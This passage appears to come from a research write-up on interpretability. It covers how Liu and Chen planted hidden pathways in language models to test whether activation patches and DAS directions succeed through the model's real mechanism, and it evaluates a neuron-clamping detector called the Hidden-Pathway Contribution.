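- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and stop each one from leaving its natural range, so that only their combination is unnatural.

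To label an intervention, Liu and Chen ran it with the planted pathways on and then off. They called it pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. They called it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. For example, if switching them off reduces the margin from 2 to 0.5, the intervention is pathway-dominated but still gives the same answer. If the margin instead falls to −0.5, the answer changes, and the intervention is also a wrong-mechanism success.

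The study covers 928 configurations that differ in model, task, edited position, pathway family and random seed. Of these, 888 are main runs (72 in GPT-2 small and 816 in the larger models), and the rest check seeds, hardware and instruction tuning. A typical configuration has 1,500 interventions, including full activation patches, mean-difference vectors at up to five times their normal strength, and DAS directions. The labels are exact for the planted pathways, but they don't show whether an intervention also used a hidden pathway that was already in the model.

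### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's detector doesn't use these labels. It tests whether an altered run's answer depends on neurons working outside their normal range:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Apply the intervention and record the answer and its margin.
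3. Apply the intervention again, but clamp each later neuron to the range recorded for that answer. A neuron below its range moves up to the lower limit, and one above its range moves down to the upper limit. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives input from clamped neurons.
4. Subtract the clamped margin from the margin in step 2, count a negative result as 0, and divide by the median margin on natural prompts.

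The result is the Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). If the intervention gives a margin of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the median natural margin is 3, then HPC is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. This means that out-of-range activity contributes as much to the intervention's margin as a typical prompt has in total.

In the three-unit network, this test distinguishes the two patched inputs. Unit 3 is always 0 on natural class-A activations, so clamping it lowers the score of the patched B1 from 0.5 to 0. For the patched B2, unit 1 is 0.25, which is within its natural range, so clamping changes nothing.

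### How the detectors compare

The simplest alternatives measure how unusual the activation is at the edited site, such as its distance from the nearest natural activation or from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest. Liu and Chen compared these distances with HPC by their AUC for picking out wrong-mechanism successes from all successful interventions, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows average AUCs for the gender task, and "visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. The last column uses a version of HPC that projects each later layer's MLP activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural ones, then clamps them.

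| Model | Site distance, visible | HPC, visible | Site distance, in-range | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.30 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Both site distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small edit, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, the low scores partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, and the same pattern may not hold for pathways that arise in training. On subject–verb agreement, the distances did about as well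 as chance in the Pythia models. Algorithm 1's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 across all the tests.

HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on visible pathways in all four models and both tasks. These scores somewhat overstate its performance, because clamping a silent unit to 0 is almost the same as switching it off, which is how Liu and Chen made the labels. The scores are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the configurations for GPT-2 small on the gender task, HPC fell to between 0.68 and 0.77 on visible pathways, still well above the 0.41 to 0.44 for distance from the fitted surface. Rerunning one configuration on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21.

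In-range pathways are the more informative test because the clamp can't remove them neuron by neuron. HPC scored 0.94 on them for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but 0.70 or less in every other combination of model and task. The projection helped in the larger models, except on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, where no detector was reliably better than chance. Patching one component often creates an unnatural combination of normal values, which is difficult to recognise.

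### False alarms on harmless changes

A useful detector also has to ignore harmless changes. Liu and Chen measured false alarms in a small synthetic network with ten classes. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the harmful interventions, then counted how many harmless null-space changes it flagged.

| Detector | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 94.8% |
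| Distance from a locally fitted surface | 93.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance (scaled by natural variation) | 99.6% |
| Algorithm 1 | 4.0% |
| HPC | 0.0% |

A site distance can't distinguish a large change that doesn't affect later layers from one that does. HPC is 0% by definition for the first kind, because all later activity stays the same and the clamp has nothing extra to remove. This result applies only to changes that are null in this strict sense. A perfectly compensated change is also in the behavioural null space of the final output, but it alters later activity, so its HPC can be above 0.

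### Training can find the hidden pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS directions in models with visible planted pathways, 81–100% of the successful patches on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS training favors any direction that changes the answer, so it can find a planted pathway if using that pathway is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

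They also trained restricted DAS directions, which had to avoid both the 32 directions of greatest variation at the edited site and the direction DAS had found in the original model. On the gender task with visible pathways, these patches still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, and most successes were pathway-dominated. This reproduces the problem Makelov and colleagues found, in a setting where the correct diagnosis is known.

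In GPT-2 small, a penalty on unnatural activity in later MLP layers corrected most of this for ordinary DAS. Unlike the counterfactual-latent loss, the penalty applies to the layers after the edit. On the gender task, it reduced the pathway-dominated share of successes from nearly 100% to under 5% for visible pathways, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It didn't fix the restricted searches, in which at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

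### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then looked for signs of hidden pathways in the original models, and added the indirect object identification task for three of them. They counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For full patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for any model and task.

Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. When the search had to avoid only one or four of the main directions, HPC exceeded 1 in about 31% of its successes on subject–verb agreement and 12–14% on the gender task. All of these cases came from edits to the final token at layer 20. HPC never exceeded 1 when Liu and Chen clamped only neurons that are almost never active naturally, so the interventions seem to have driven ordinary neurons outside their normal range. This looks like the effect of the visible planted pathways, but it can't be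 confirmed without labels.

In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, searches that had to avoid only one main direction succeeded on an average of 24–33% of examples, depending on the task. None of their 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This suggests that a restricted search can also succeed because the model spreads real information over many directions.

In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The low rates in the original models are therefore good evidence against heavy reliance on out-of-range MLP neurons in these tasks, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of neurons. HPC also doesn't clamp attention heads or neurons at earlier tokens, and Liu and Chen analysed only about half of the later MLP layers in the two largest models.

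### Applying the clamp to compensated directions

The same procedure can test an ablation that left the answer unchanged. If clamping the later neurons then lowers the margin, the answer stayed the same partly because of unusual activity in those neurons. If the margin doesn't change, the direction may be null, or the compensation may have stayed within the ranges used for clamping.

The table shows the results of applying the clamp to the toy network and some other simple cases. In each case, removing the direction leaves the output unchanged or nearly unchanged.

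| What responds to the removal | Recorded range | Value after removal | Does the clamp expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, recorded only on inputs with a = b = 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 | Yes, the output falls from 1 to 0 |
| The same neuron, recorded also on a = 0, b = 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | No |
| Counterweight that writes −0.7x, where x varies from 0 to 1 | −0.7 to 0 | 0 | No |
| Backup attention head | Not recorded | Higher than before | No |
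| Nothing | Any | Unchanged | No |

A fully dormant backup neuron meets Grant and colleagues' definition of a hidden pathway because it's inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only after an intervention. HPC can detect it, but can't distinguish restoring a lost signal from adding one the model never had. The result also depends on the reference prompts. Adding a single kind of input to the toy's recorded range hides the backup, even with the same network and ablation. For real models, a broad set of reference text would make the ranges more representative but could make compensation harder to find.

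Counterweights are a more serious difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues found that later units respond in proportion even while the upstream signal stays between its values for a true statement and its false partner, so the response doesn't require an extreme upstream activation. It doesn't depend on clamping one neuron either, since the same units responded to a learned change in the singular values of the model's weights. HPC might still catch some counterweights, because it records a separate range for each answer. If a model still answers "true" after an ablation, but a later neuron has moved to a value typical of false statements, the clamp could pull that neuron back into its range for "true". Liu and Chen didn't test this.

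Freezing later components at their clean values is more sensitive than HPC because it blocks any response, even one whose new values are ordinary. It also doesn't depend on a choice of reference prompts. HPC tests whether the surviving answer needs activity outside the normal range. Either intervention can cause further compensation in components that remain free. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this makes the clamped margin an imperfect estimate of what the answer depended on. Clamping the intact run as well would show how much of the drop comes from the clamp itself.

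The planted units push towards an answer and don't replace anything that an ablation removes, so the AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 don't measure how well HPC finds self-repair. The same design could include planted backups. A unit that reads −v would activate when the projection onto v falls below its lowest natural value, and it could write the missing amount of v back into the stream. Switching the unit off would show exactly how much of the output it had preserved. This would work only if removing v took the projection below that value. If natural projections run from −2 to 2, setting one to 0 would not activate the backup.
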